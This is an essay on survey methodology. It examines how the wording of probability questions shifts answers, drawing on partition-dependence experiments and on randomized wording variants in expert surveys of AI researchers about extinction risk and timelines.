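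A second experiment, with 42 other people, tested whether the many-outcomes wording simply makes any event sound less likely. Participants judged the chance that the hottest day would fall on a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so the many-outcomes wording suggests 71% and should raise the answer. The mean rose from 61% with the yes-or-no wording to 72%. In a third experiment, 73 people judged a job applicant after reading a letter of recommendation. Even with this evidence, the median was 40% with the yes-or-no wording and 23% with the many-outcomes wording. In the last experiment, 144 people chose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $50 if General Motors had the best day of any share in the index. The bet was chosen by 23% of people given the yes-or-no wording and 11% of those given the other wording.

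The original four experiments had small samples by present standards. Ding and Feldman repeated them with 603 Americans recruited in 2024 through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each participant answered all the questions in random order. The questions had yes-or-no wordings for 300 participants and wordings that suggested many outcomes for the other 303. Ding and Feldman replaced Illinois with Michigan in the lacrosse question, which now covered seven teams, and replaced General Motors with IBM. The study was a registered report. Espinosa (2025), who handled its peer review, records in *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing* that none of the data existed when the journal platform accepted the plan.

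| Question | Equal shares suggested | Mean answers | Effect size, 2003 | Effect size, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50% or 14% | 31.9% and 26.7% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Michigan wins the lacrosse league | 50% or 14% | 27.7% and 25.1% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| IBM is the best share of the day | 50% or 3% | 19.8% and 18.0% | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| A weekday is the hottest day | 50% or 71% | 56.8% and 66.9% | 0.87 | 0.48 |
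| The applicant gets a job | 50% or 10% | 59.9% and 47.5% | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The effect size is the gap between the two means divided by the typical spread of the answers. Psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. The 2003 figure of 0.55 covers the first three questions together, because Fox and Rottenstreich didn't report them separately.

The weather and job effects clearly replicated. The lacrosse effect was borderline, with a significant difference on a rank-based test (p = 0.021) but not on a test of means (p = 0.075). The IBM question showed no significant difference on either test. The betting result also did not replicate. 21% of participants took the bet under the yes-or-no wording and 24% under the other, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result.

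Ding and Feldman call this a mostly successful replication. Their plan was to count it as successful if three or four of the four experiments succeeded, and as mixed if one or two did. But the first experiment had three questions, and they decided only after seeing the data that succeeding on two was enough for it to count as a success. If they had required all three, the overall result would have been "mixed". Judging by the results for each question seems fairer than relying on either label.

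The drop in effect sizes also overstates how much weaker the bias was. In the weekday question, the wording moved the mean by 11 points in 2003 and 10 in the replication. The effect size fell by almost half because the online participants' answers varied more. In the job question, the gap between the medians was 17 points in 2003 and 20 in the replication.

The means give a rough estimate of the weight people put on equal shares. In the weighted-average model, the gap between the mean answers to two wordings is that weight multiplied by the gap between the two equal shares. The estimated weights are about 0.15 for Sunday, 0.08 for lacrosse, 0.04 for IBM, 0.47 for the weekday question and 0.31 for the job applicant. This assumes that each wording made everybody think of the intended number of outcomes. If only some people did, those people's weights were higher. Even so, the estimates range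 from 0.04 to 0.47 within one group of people, which suggests that the bias can't be measured once and then corrected for everywhere.

The job question had one of the higher weights although people had a letter to judge by, so having some evidence about a case doesn't remove the effect. But only 5% of people answered around 50% with the yes-or-no wording, against 8% with the other wording, and the median answer to the yes-or-no wording was 70%. Perhaps the letter made the applicant sound good, and the wording that compared her with the rest reminded people that the company would hire only 10 out of 100. If so, the answers differed because people thought of different evidence, not because they counted categories.

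Ding and Feldman suggest that partition dependence may be weaker in financial questions, since the two clear failures both involved share prices. The order of the questions may also have affected the results. Among people who saw the IBM probability question first, the means were 21.9% and 13.9%. The ranking test found a difference even under the stricter standard set in advance for this check (p = 0.004), but the test of means did not. Among everyone else, the wording made no difference. People who have just answered four similar questions may treat them all alike out of habit. The researchers think the effect of order was probably very small, because the two groups' margins of error overlapped.

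The bet result may have failed to replicate for other reasons. Fox and Rottenstreich had promised to pay some participants according to their choices, while the replication paid everyone a fixed fee. One peer reviewer thought the result pointed to a difference between choices and stated probabilities. If so, wording that changes a survey answer might not change what the respondent would do about the risk, although the brain-scan experiment suggests that listing outcomes can change decisions.

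The IBM question deserves attention in AI surveys, despite its nonsignificant result, because its answers were the lowest of the five. Its medians were 10% and 5%. That would be a large relative difference for a published risk estimate, but with 603 people it was not statistically significant (p = 0.092).

Ding and Feldman also asked each person for the probability that the event would not happen. For nine of the ten combinations of question and wording, the mean probabilities of the event happening and not happening added up to between 97% and 102%. The exception was IBM with the many-outcomes wording, at 93.5%. The wording could therefore shift both estimates while their sum stayed close to 100%, so checking that a respondent's answers add up to 100% won't reveal this bias.

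### Search planners, traders and decision analysts

When a hiker disappears, police and volunteers divide a search area into segments and estimate the probability that the hiker is in each one, or in the "rest of the world" outside the area. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, studied 32 men who had trained in this method and had planned 26 searches on average. He showed them a map and described a missing deer hunter. They first judged the chance that the hunter was inside the search area and the chance that he had left it. Half of them then judged the chance that he was in each of five segments of the area, while the other half judged the chance that he had left by each of five routes. Everyone then judged the two overall chances again.

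| Group | First overall judgment | Sum of the five parts | Second overall judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five segments inside the area | 82% | 107% | 85% |
| Five routes out of the area | 19% | 72% | 22% |

Twenty-five of the 32 planners gave the parts a higher total probability than the whole. The probabilities for the five routes added up to almost four times the probability of the hunter leaving the area at all. But some planners may have misread the question as "if the hunter left, which way did he go?", in which case their answers should add up to 100%. The totals varied widely (a standard deviation of 58 points), which is consistent with some planners having read it that way.

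The last column shows that the planners raised their overall estimate by only 3 points after considering five ways out. The difference between the groups in how their estimates changed was statistically significant, but only 11 of the 32 men raised their estimate for the possibility they had broken down. Adding up separate answers changed the overall estimate much more than thinking through the ways an event could happen. An AI survey that describes several routes to catastrophe and then asks for one probability should therefore give a much lower figure than one that asks about each route and adds the answers.

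Experience didn't make the planners more consistent. Of the 16 who had done the most searches, 8 raised their overall estimate after the exercise, compared with 3 of the 16 who had done the fewest. The difference could be chance, and because the missing hunter was fictional, there was no correct answer to show whether the experienced planners' changes were improvements. The two groups were about equally inconsistent in the totals they gave for the parts. Hill also cites a 2003 study by Cahan and colleagues in which 65% of physicians gave the possible causes of a patient's chest pain probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

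The mechanics in the fault-tree experiment did somewhat better than the students. They put about 41% of the delays that belonged to the missing branches in "all other problems", compared with 16% for students given the same pruned tree. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh given these figures, though the mechanics still left out more than half of the delays that belonged in that category.

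Skill with probabilities, as distinct from knowledge of a subject, seems to do little to prevent subadditive judgments, in which the probabilities given to the parts of an event add up to more than the probability given to the whole. *The Impact of Extreme Events in Decisions Under Uncertainty* describes professional options traders whom Fox had studied with two colleagues. The traders priced simple games of chance correctly, by multiplying each prize by its probability. They used the same method to price bets on familiar shares, but their probabilities were subadditive, so they asked for more money when an event was described more specifically.

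Fox and Clemen found that the bias shrinks with knowledge of the subject but persists even among leading decision analysts, who draw up lists of outcomes for other people to judge. Together, the studies suggest that knowledge of the particular question reduces the bias, and that training in probability does not replace that knowledge.

Kelly See, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich reported in *Between Ignorance and Truth* (2006) that partition dependence was weaker among people who were more confident in what they had learned. But confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, so a confident person may give the same answer under every wording and still be wrong. In one of the experiments that Slovic and colleagues describe, people gave odds of 100 to 1 that they had correctly picked the more common of two causes of death, and were right 73% of the time.

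### Are AI researchers like these experts?

AI researchers use probability in their work, as do decision analysts and options traders, but knowing how often the outcomes occur seemed to be what helped people in the experiments. A mechanic has seen hundreds of flat batteries, and the physicians in Tel Aviv could have remembered patients who survived heart attacks. Nobody has seen an AI catastrophe, and most of what AI researchers know is about building AI systems, which is relevant to only part of the question. Another part is whether a society could recover from losing control of its AI systems, and political scientists and historians are as relevant to that as programmers are.

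Slovic and colleagues suspect that when experts have to go beyond their data and rely on judgment, they may be as prone to overconfidence as lay people. One of their examples is an official American study of the chance that a nuclear reactor core would melt. A review committee later concluded that the study had understated its uncertainty but couldn't say by how much. People who forecast human extinction from AI have much less data than the reactor engineers, who had records of failed pumps and valves.

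Yes-or-no questions pull answers toward 50%, which could further distort estimates of AI catastrophe. Fox, writing after the attacks of September 11, 2001, applied the idea to air travel. A passenger who wonders whether "this plane" will be hijacked has two possibilities in mind and might start from 50%. One who remembers that more than 20,000 domestic flights leave American airports every day might start from 1 in 20,000, supposing there is a hijacking that day. AI has no similar class of comparable cases, so someone who wants to start from a low number has to choose one, perhaps past technologies or past predictions of doom, and others can reject that choice.

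AI researchers, however, may be less sensitive to wording than the people in these experiments. Most participants were seeing their car, patient or job applicant for the first time, whereas many AI researchers have heard the question about extinction before, and some repeat the same number whenever somebody asks. Those who do should hardly react to a change of wording, whether or not their number is accurate. ESPAI asked some respondents how much they had thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so it should be possible to check whether wording changed answers most among those who had thought about this least. That group gave the same median as everyone else, but this doesn't settle the question, because two groups can agree under one wording and differ under another.

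AI researchers seem more likely to be affected, as Hill's planners were, than to be immune. The experiments are a much better basis for predicting the direction of the effect than its size, because none included a question about an event that was both unprecedented and global, and the size varied a great deal even among everyday questions.

### Ways to correct the answers

The simplest remedy is to ask the same question with several partitions and compare the answers. This shows how much the answers depend on the list of categories, but averaging them doesn't remove the bias. In the earlier example, a person believes the chance of catastrophe is 1% and puts a weight of 0.2 on equal shares. That person answers 10.8% with two categories and 4.8% with five. The average is 7.8%, which is still far too high for someone who believes the chance is 1%.

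An analyst can do better by using the gap between the answers. The equal shares differ by 30 points and the answers by 6, so the weight must be 0.2, and removing its effect gives back the original 1%. This works only if the weight is the same for both questions and respondents don't think of new evidence because of the wording. The weights implied by the 2025 replication give little reason to expect that. Small errors in the weight also matter, since assuming 0.15 instead of 0.2 would raise the corrected answer to the two-category question from 1% to about 4%.

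Clemen and Ulu proposed a correction that uses differences between answers in another way and depends on a property they call interior additivity. Suppose a person's unbiased probability that some technology will arrive is 30% by 2040, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2060. If the person gives a weight of 0.2 to equal shares, which are 50% each in a yes-or-no question, the three answers are 34%, 42% and 58%. Each answer includes 10 points from the equal share, so subtracting one answer from the next removes them and leaves 8 points for the 2040s and 16 for the 2050s. Both are too small, but the second decade is correctly twice as likely as the first, so an analyst only has to scale the numbers up.

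Clemen and Ulu found that their method reduced partition dependence, though they describe the evidence as preliminary. They studied quantities such as dates or prices, which can be divided into consecutive ranges. The subtraction works for ranges in the middle but is less helpful at the ends, because there is nothing beyond the last category to subtract. Catastrophe is usually the last category in AI surveys, so the method would help least with the estimate that most needs correcting.

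A cruder correction is to rescale the answers so that they add up to 100%. Hill notes that some software for search planners already corrects probabilities that add up to too much. Dividing the Tel Aviv physicians' answers by 1.64 makes them add up to 100% and lowers their estimate of the chance of dying in hospital from 14% to 8.5%. All four answers were above the published frequencies, so this at least moves them in the right direction. But rescaling can't add a possibility that people forgot. The students' answers about the pruned fault tree already added up to 100%, and they were still badly wrong about "all other problems".

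People could instead think harder about the neglected side before they answer. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors break up broad categories and compare possibilities at a similar level of detail. Hill suggests that search planners start by considering how the missing person could have left the area. He worries that this could make them abandon the area too soon, so he also considers having half the team start with each possibility, that the person left or is still there. Neither Hill nor Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether their advice makes estimates more accurate. In Hill's experiment, the exercise moved overall estimates by a few points, which is small compared with the differences between many AI survey results.

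The last option is to let people give a range. For the question about Sunday, someone unsure whether to think of two possibilities or seven could answer "between 14% and 50%". *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) reports two studies in which people without special training gave a lower and an upper probability. The wording influenced the ranges too, so the format doesn't remove the bias. But when the wording suggested the wrong partition, some people widened their range to cover both that partition and the correct one.

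A wide range can thus show the survey's designers that a respondent saw more than one way to divide the possibilities, which they couldn't see from a single number. A narrow range is harder to trust. Slovic and colleagues report that when people set limits that an uncertain quantity should fall outside only 2% of the time, it falls outside them 20% to 50% of the time. In one test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation gave way. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges contained it.

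## Randomized changes of wording in surveys of AI researchers

ESPAI allows a more direct test of how wording affects AI researchers' answers than the experiments on cars, patients and missing hunters, which tested other people on other subjects. For several questions, its software randomly chose which version each researcher saw. The groups should therefore hold the same views on average, so any difference in their answers comes from the wording or from chance.

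### Three versions of one question

Grace and colleagues varied the extinction-or-disempowerment question to learn how worrying different scenarios are, what researchers expect to happen, and how much difference wording makes. One set of questions can't easily do all three, because the versions describe different events. A difference in answers can therefore reflect what researchers believe, how they react to the wording, or both.

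The team introduced the general version and the version about control in 2022, and added the version with a time limit in 2023.

| Cause or limit in the question | Year | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 15.7% | 22.1 points | 5% |
| AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 points | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 20.5% | 26.2 points | 10% |
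| Human inability to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 19.4% | 26 points | 10% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 5% |

The version about control covers fewer cases than the general one, yet its mean and median were higher in both years. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes the event in this version as "necessarily less probable", and Grace (2022) calls its median "weirdly more" than the general version's.

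### How likely the gap is to be luck

Grace suggested at the time that the gap might exist only because different people had answered the two versions. The published figures are enough to check this. The standard error of a difference between two means is roughly the size of gap that random assignment alone would produce:

standard error = √(SD₁²/N₁ + SD₂²/N₂)

SD is the standard deviation of each group's answers and N is the number of answers. For 2023 the standard error is √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661), or about 1.2 points, and the gap was 3.2 points. For 2022 the standard error is about 2.7 points and the gap was 4.8.

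If the wording made no difference and researchers thought that every AI catastrophe would come from a loss of control, the true gap would be zero. Chance would then produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 4 times in 100 for the 2022 survey and 4 times in 1,000 for the 2023 survey. If researchers also had other causes in mind, the true gap would be negative, and chance would produce such a gap even less often.

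A gap of similar size appeared in 2023, when nine times as many people received the general version and four times as many received the control version as in 2022. Averaging the two gaps, with more weight on the more precise one, gives 3.5 points, with a standard error of 1.1. Some researchers may have answered in both years, so the two rounds may not be fully independent. Still, chance no longer explains the difference in means well, though it was a reasonable explanation when only the 2022 results were available.

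The 3.2 points are also a minimum estimate of the wording's effect. If researchers believe that half of the risk comes from other causes, such as people misusing AI they fully control, a coherent mean for the control version would be 8.1%, and the wording would have added 11.3 points. The true effect depends on how researchers divide the risk among causes, which none of the three versions measures.

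### Why the median doubled

A rise in the median from 5% to 10% sounds much more dramatic than a rise in the mean from 16.2% to 19.4%. The shares of researchers who gave a probability of at least 10% show what happened:

| Version in 2023 | Gave 10% or more | Median | Span of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 47% | 5% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control AI | 51% | 10% | 29 points |
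| AI advances, within 100 years | 41% | 5% | 19.9 points |

(At one point Grace and colleagues describe these as the shares who answered "greater than 10%". That must be a slip, because if 51% had answered more than 10%, the median would have been above 10%.)

Most answers are round numbers, so few lie between 5% and 10%. The median therefore jumps from 5% to 10% when the share of respondents giving 10% or more passes half. In the control version, about 340 of the 661 researchers, just over half, gave 10% or more. If ten of them had chosen 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%.

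The median can also stay the same when opinion changes. Adding the time limit lowered the share giving 10% or more by 6 points but left the median unchanged, even though this was a bigger change than the 4-point rise that doubled the median. Both changes have a standard error of about 2.4 points, so chance could quite easily have produced the rise but is a less likely explanation for the drop. Grace had suspected in 2022 that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%, and the larger survey supports this.

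The same caution applies to comparisons between groups. Grace and colleagues report a median of 10% among researchers who earned their first degree in Asia, and 5% among those who earned it in Europe or North America. That gap might reflect a large difference of opinion, or it might arise from only a few people in every hundred choosing 10% instead of 5%.

The spans in the last column are more informative. A span of 19 points is consistent with the middle half of answers running from 1% to 20%, and a span of 29 points with 1% to 30%. If that's right, the least worried quarter of researchers answered 1% or less under both wordings, while the most worried quarter answered at least 20% under one and at least 30% under the other. Naming loss of control seems to have shifted the upper part of the distribution but not the bottom.

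### Why naming loss of control might raise the answers

Besides chance, AI Impacts suggested the representativeness heuristic as an explanation, in which people judge how likely something is by how well it matches their picture of how such things happen. A flood caused by an earthquake can seem more likely than a flood from any cause, because the earthquake makes the story easier to imagine. An AI system escaping human control is a familiar story from films and research papers, so it is easier to imagine than unspecified "future AI advances".

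Support theory is also consistent with this. Under its inequalities, a general description can't have more support than the full list of its cases, but a single vivid case can have more support than the general description. If one person's answers matched the two means, naming the cause would have raised the support for catastrophe, relative to the alternative, by only about a quarter. The same increase would raise an answer of 1% to 1.2% and an answer of 20% to 24%, which roughly fits the pattern of the low end of the answers staying fixed while the high end rises.

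The tendency to divide probability equally among outcomes can't explain the gap, because both versions ask for one probability and the equal share is 50% in each. If the cause is psychological, respondents must be reacting to the content of the words.

Respondents may also have misread the control version. Its wording is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction", and a hurried reader could take the inability for granted and judge only how likely it would be to end in catastrophe. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of losing control, and a 40% chance of catastrophe if that happens, should answer 12% but would answer 40% on this reading. A few such mistakes would be enough to produce a gap like the one in 2023. If one respondent in ten answered 50% instead of 16.2%, the mean would rise by 3.4 points, slightly more than that gap. The misreading would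 also raise the top of the distribution more than the bottom.

Researchers may also disagree about what counts as a cause. Some may feel that human failures cause catastrophes and "AI advances" don't. They could give the control version a higher probability than the general version without contradicting themselves, because they don't see the second event as part of the first. Others may read "inability to control" broadly enough to include governments failing to stop criminals from using AI. Under that reading, the two events cover nearly the same outcomes, which could explain equal answers but not a higher one for the control version.

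I can't separate these explanations with the published results, but one more version of the question could.

A question about "future AI advances, for example through human inability to control AI systems" would name the cause but still ask about the general event. If naming the cause brings more evidence to mind, the answers should be higher than for the general version. If the gap arose because people took the loss of control for granted, the answers should be about the same as for the general version.

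### What the 100-year limit shows

Adding "within the next 100 years" lowered the mean from 16.2 to 14.4, a drop of 1.8 points with a standard error of about 1.1. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to about 4 points. Taken at face value, the means imply that 89% of the risk falls within the century, but the data are compatible with anything from about three quarters to all of it.

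Either inattention or researchers' beliefs could explain an effect this small. The combined forecast put the 50% date for HLMI at 2047. A researcher who accepts that date and expects the danger to come soon afterwards has little reason to put much risk after 2123. But the forecast for full automation of occupations put the 50% date at 2116, which left nearly half of its probability after 2123. A researcher with that forecast in mind should have lowered their answer much more, unless they expected a catastrophe well before full automation.

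AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so it should be possible to check whether the limit mattered more to researchers who expected HLMI late. If it didn't, that would suggest respondents weren't reading carefully. A ten-year limit would be a stricter test, because almost nobody could think it makes no difference.

### Larger effects in the questions about timing

ESPAI's forecasts of when machines will outperform people date from October 2023. AI has advanced so fast since then that the forecasts are useful here only as evidence of how wording affects answers.

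Earlier surveys also found a large gap between the forecasts for all tasks (HLMI) and for all occupations, like the 69-year gap here. It was 104 years in 2022 (2060 and 2164), and Grace and colleagues report that it was more than sixty years in 2016. Since occupations consist of tasks, full automation of occupations should come no later than HLMI. The forecasts put it later, so they are logically inconsistent, as were the answers to the control version.

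The earlier questions about particular jobs may be partly responsible. Respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. The most common answers were computing and mathematical jobs, so many respondents had just been thinking about why work like their own is hard to automate. This resembles what support theory calls unpacking the alternative, in which describing the alternative to a hypothesis in more detail lowers the probability people assign to the hypothesis. The job questions may also have improved the answers, because "all occupations" are automated only when the last one is, and people who think of typical tasks will name a date that is too early for "every task".

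Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume undisturbed science. That instruction could account for part of the gap, but it would account for most of it only if researchers thought a severe disruption was quite likely. Suppose they gave full automation an 80% chance of arriving by 2116 without a disruption. To lower that estimate to 50%, they would have to expect a 37.5% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent it. Grace and colleagues also suspect, from testing the questions, that some people think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks, or estimate when firms will adopt the machines instead of when the machines will be feasible.

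The survey also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues extended that rate of progress forward and got a median of 19 years to cover the rest, close to the 24 years forecast for all tasks and far below the 93 for all occupations. The occupation forecast therefore looks like the outlier, though reaching human-level ability in one research area is easier than automating every job in the economy.

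The effect of the answer format is easier to isolate because the definition of HLMI was the same for everyone. The combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years for respondents who gave dates for fixed probabilities, and in 34 years for those who gave probabilities for fixed periods of 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues calculated these figures by fitting a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. Asking about fixed periods had also produced later forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The researchers don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

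Neither form of the pull toward equal shares explains this doubling. A pull toward 50% wouldn't change the answer of someone who believes that HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years. Someone who spread 100% evenly over the four periods separated by 10, 20 and 40 years would reach 50% at 20 years, well short of 34. Perhaps asking when the chance will reach 90% leads people to assume that it will. Respondents could type "never", and some did, but the format doesn't encourage that answer.

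Setting the effects side by side gives a rough idea of their relative size:

| Change in the question | Lower answer | Higher answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks or all occupations | 24 years | 93 years | 3.9 |
| Fixed probabilities or fixed years | 17 years | 34 years | 2.0 |
| AI advances or inability to control AI | 16.2% | 19.4% | 1.2 |
| With or without the 100-year limit | 14.4% | 16.2% | 1.1 |

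The ratios aren't strictly comparable, since a number of years has no upper limit and a probability does. The timing questions also changed either the definition and the preceding questions or the whole answer format, while the catastrophe questions changed only a few words in one sentence, which gave respondents much less to react to. The ratios therefore don't show that researchers have firmer views about catastrophe than about dates.

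### An added example that made no difference

ESPAI also varied the wording of a question about policy. It defined AI safety research, listed four examples, and asked how much society should prioritize such research, on a five-point scale from "much less" to "much more". In 2023, half of the respondents also saw a fifth example, about finding and reducing biases in AI models so that their decisions are fair.

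The new example could well have changed the answers, because it put discrimination and extinction under one heading, and researchers who care about one often disagree about priorities with those who care about the other. But the two groups' answers were almost identical. The effect size was 0.03 and the p-value was 0.564, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than half the time. Grace and colleagues therefore combined the 1,329 answers.

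The result shows that not every edit changes researchers' answers, and it fits the finding by Sloman and colleagues that one more typical example adds little. It is also compatible with the result about control. The gap between the control and general versions in 2023 corresponds to a small effect size of about 0.13, and the safety question, with 1,329 people, could confidently rule out only effects larger than about 0.14. The safety question also measured an attitude on a five-point scale, where a slight change of mind may not change anyone's answer.

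### Whether the questions inflate the risk

Critics of ESPAI object to its questions on broader grounds than the gap of a few points between versions. Scientific American quoted Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who declined to take part after reading the questions. He argued that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. He also objected to questions that tell respondents to assume HLMI will exist, because almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He objected that the survey encourages speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen.

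Some critics connected the framing to AI Impacts' funders, several of whom support effective altruism, a movement that has increasingly focused on existential threats from AI. Funding is a fair reason to look closely at the questions, but the comparisons between randomized versions don't depend on anyone's motives, and outsiders can repeat them with the published answers.

Katja Grace told the magazine that it's important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. She gave a fuller defence in the *FAQ* that AI Impacts published in October 2025. The survey had four questions about outcomes like extinction, including the five-outcome question. The median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. She concludes that the median researcher sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similar, and that this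 finding is "robust across question variants".

The randomized versions don't support van Erven's objection if it means that the wording inflates the numbers. The control version comes closest to naming a mechanism, and respondents gave it higher estimates. A detailed and far-fetched mechanism might well lower the estimates, but a plausible one would probably raise the headline figure. Dietterich's point about the assumption of HLMI applies only to the five-outcome question, which had the lowest mean of the four questions, at 9%.

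His broader point, that a question about extinction makes extinction seem more likely, is harder to dismiss. It is close to what both psychological theories predict for a question that names a catastrophe and no other future. Agreement between versions can't refute it, because all four mention human extinction and would share any bias that comes from mentioning it. In Clemen and Ulu's weighted average, a researcher who sees no risk at all but puts a weight of 0.1 on equal shares would answer 0.1 × 50%, or 5%, to all three versions of the extinction-or-disempowerment question. The three answers would agree, but each would overstate the risk the researcher sees.

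The five-outcome question is therefore the most valuable part of Grace's defence, since it differs from the other three much more than they differ from one another. With five categories the equal share is 20%, and the same researcher would give "extremely bad" only 2%. The actual median was 5%, so a bias toward equal shares can't explain all four results by itself. The bias can't affect everyone either, because AI Impacts reports that a quarter of respondents in 2022 gave "extremely bad" a probability of 0%, and anyone with the bias would have given a higher number.

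Answers to the four questions also differ more than their medians do. The mean ranges from 9% to 19.4%, and the share of researchers giving at least 10% ranges from 38% to 51%.

Under each wording, at least half of the researchers gave 5% or more, so Grace's conclusion holds as a description of their answers. She uses it mainly to rebut the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk, and it is sufficient for that purpose. It doesn't establish that the risk is 5%, or that researchers would say 5% if the question didn't mention extinction. Grace and colleagues warn that when seemingly unimportant changes in framing have large effects, even the combined answers aren't an accurate guide. Testing Dietterich's broader point would require a version of the question that doesn't mention extinction. The survey could ask some researchers to list the long-run effects of AI they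 consider possible, and then to give a probability for each.

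## The question that divides AI's impact into five outcomes

Two philosophers at Oxford University wrote the five-outcome question before ESPAI began, for a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. Four later surveys of AI researchers reused it with small changes, so there are now five sets of answers to almost the same list of categories.

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes the original survey, which they had first reported briefly in 2014. They got 170 answers from four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of a Greek association of AI researchers, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Respondents assumed that machines would at some point be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and gave a probability to each of five long-run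 effects on humanity: "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The online form showed the total of the five numbers in green if it was 100% and in red if it wasn't.

Only the worst outcome came with an explanation, the term "existential catastrophe", which in Bostrom's writing means a catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round of ESPAI, which replaced this explanation with an example, "e.g. human extinction", and added one for the best outcome, "rapid growth in human flourishing". The labels have stayed the same since. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, run by a partly different team, that also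 used them.

### Five surveys and the equal share of 20%

The table gives the mean for each outcome in percent, with the median in brackets. Müller and Bostrom published means but no medians for this question, and Zhang and colleagues gave means for only three of the outcomes.

| Survey | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
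| ESPAI 2016 | 27 (20) | 30 (25) | 20 (20) | 14 (10) | 9 (5) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | (20) | (27) | 18 (16) | 16 (10) | 7 (2) |
| ESPAI 2022 | 24 (10) | 26 (20) | 18 (15) | 17 (10) | 14 (5) |
| ESPAI 2023 | 23 (10) | 29 (25) | 21 (20) | 18 (15) | 9 (5) |
| Equal shares | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The means are not very far from equal shares. Turning the 2023 means into five shares of 20% would require moving 13 percentage points between outcomes. The figure is 12 for the original survey, 17 for 2016, about 19 for 2019 and about 10 for 2022. The mean for "more or less neutral" is always within 3 points of 20%. This is a little odd, since it's hard to imagine machines doing every job better than people and the long-run effect being roughly neutral. A pull toward equal shares would produce this result, but so would respondents choosing the middle of a scale because they don't know.

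The low answers limit how strongly respondents could have been pulled toward equal shares. In Clemen and Ulu's weighted-average model, where w is the weight on equal shares, nobody can give one of five outcomes less than w × 20%, so a person who answers 2% has a w of at most 0.1. Half of the 2019 respondents gave "extremely bad" 2% or less, so if the model is right, at least half had little or no pull toward equal shares. In the ESPAI rounds, where the median was 5%, the same model limits w to 0.25 for at least half of the respondents.

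Estimates in the original survey varied widely between groups of respondents. The mean for "extremely bad" was 18% among the philosophy group and 24% among the people interested in artificial general intelligence, but 6% among the Greek researchers and 8% among the most cited authors. The first two groups, who had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organised, supplied about two thirds of the answers. The 8% from the most cited authors is close to the 9% from ESPAI's machine-learning researchers in 2016, so replacing "existential catastrophe" with "human extinction" may not have made much difference. However, no survey has compared the two labels directly.

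Müller and Bostrom's abstract gives the chance of a bad or extremely bad result as about one in three, the sum of the last two columns. Two of the five categories count as bad, so a respondent who knew nothing and split the probability equally among the five would have answered 40%. To the extent that respondents lean toward equal shares, adding good outcomes to the list would lower the headline figure and adding bad ones would raise it.

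The median fell from 5% in 2016 to 2% in 2019, but the mean fell only from 9% to 7%. Zhang and colleagues also scored each person's answers from −2 for "extremely bad" to +2 for "extremely good". Among the 68 people who answered in both years, the average score changed by less than 0.01. It is therefore more likely that the median fell because the respondents were different than because researchers changed their minds. Most of the 2019 respondents also saw a new definition of machine intelligence, which required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. People who saw the old definition had scores 0.15 lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI Impacts cautions against direct comparison with the 2019 figures because of such changes.

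Much of the rise in the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, to 14% in 2022, came from a few very worried researchers. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports that the share of researchers giving this outcome at least 50% grew from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. Those 9% contributed at least 4.5 of the 14 points. In 2023, only one researcher in ten gave it at least 25%. The median stayed at 5% throughout, and in 2023 it was the same among researchers in industry and in universities, and among those who took their first degrees in Asia and in North America.

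### "Extremely bad" and the question about extinction

In 2023, nearly all ESPAI respondents also answered a version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question. In 2022, AI Impacts asked only some respondents this question and got 311 answers, compared with 559 for the five-outcome question. The table compares the 2023 answers to the five-outcome question with those to the general version of the extinction-or-disempowerment question.

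| 2023 result | "Extremely bad" | Extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 9% | 16.2% |
| Gave at least 10% | 38% | 47% |

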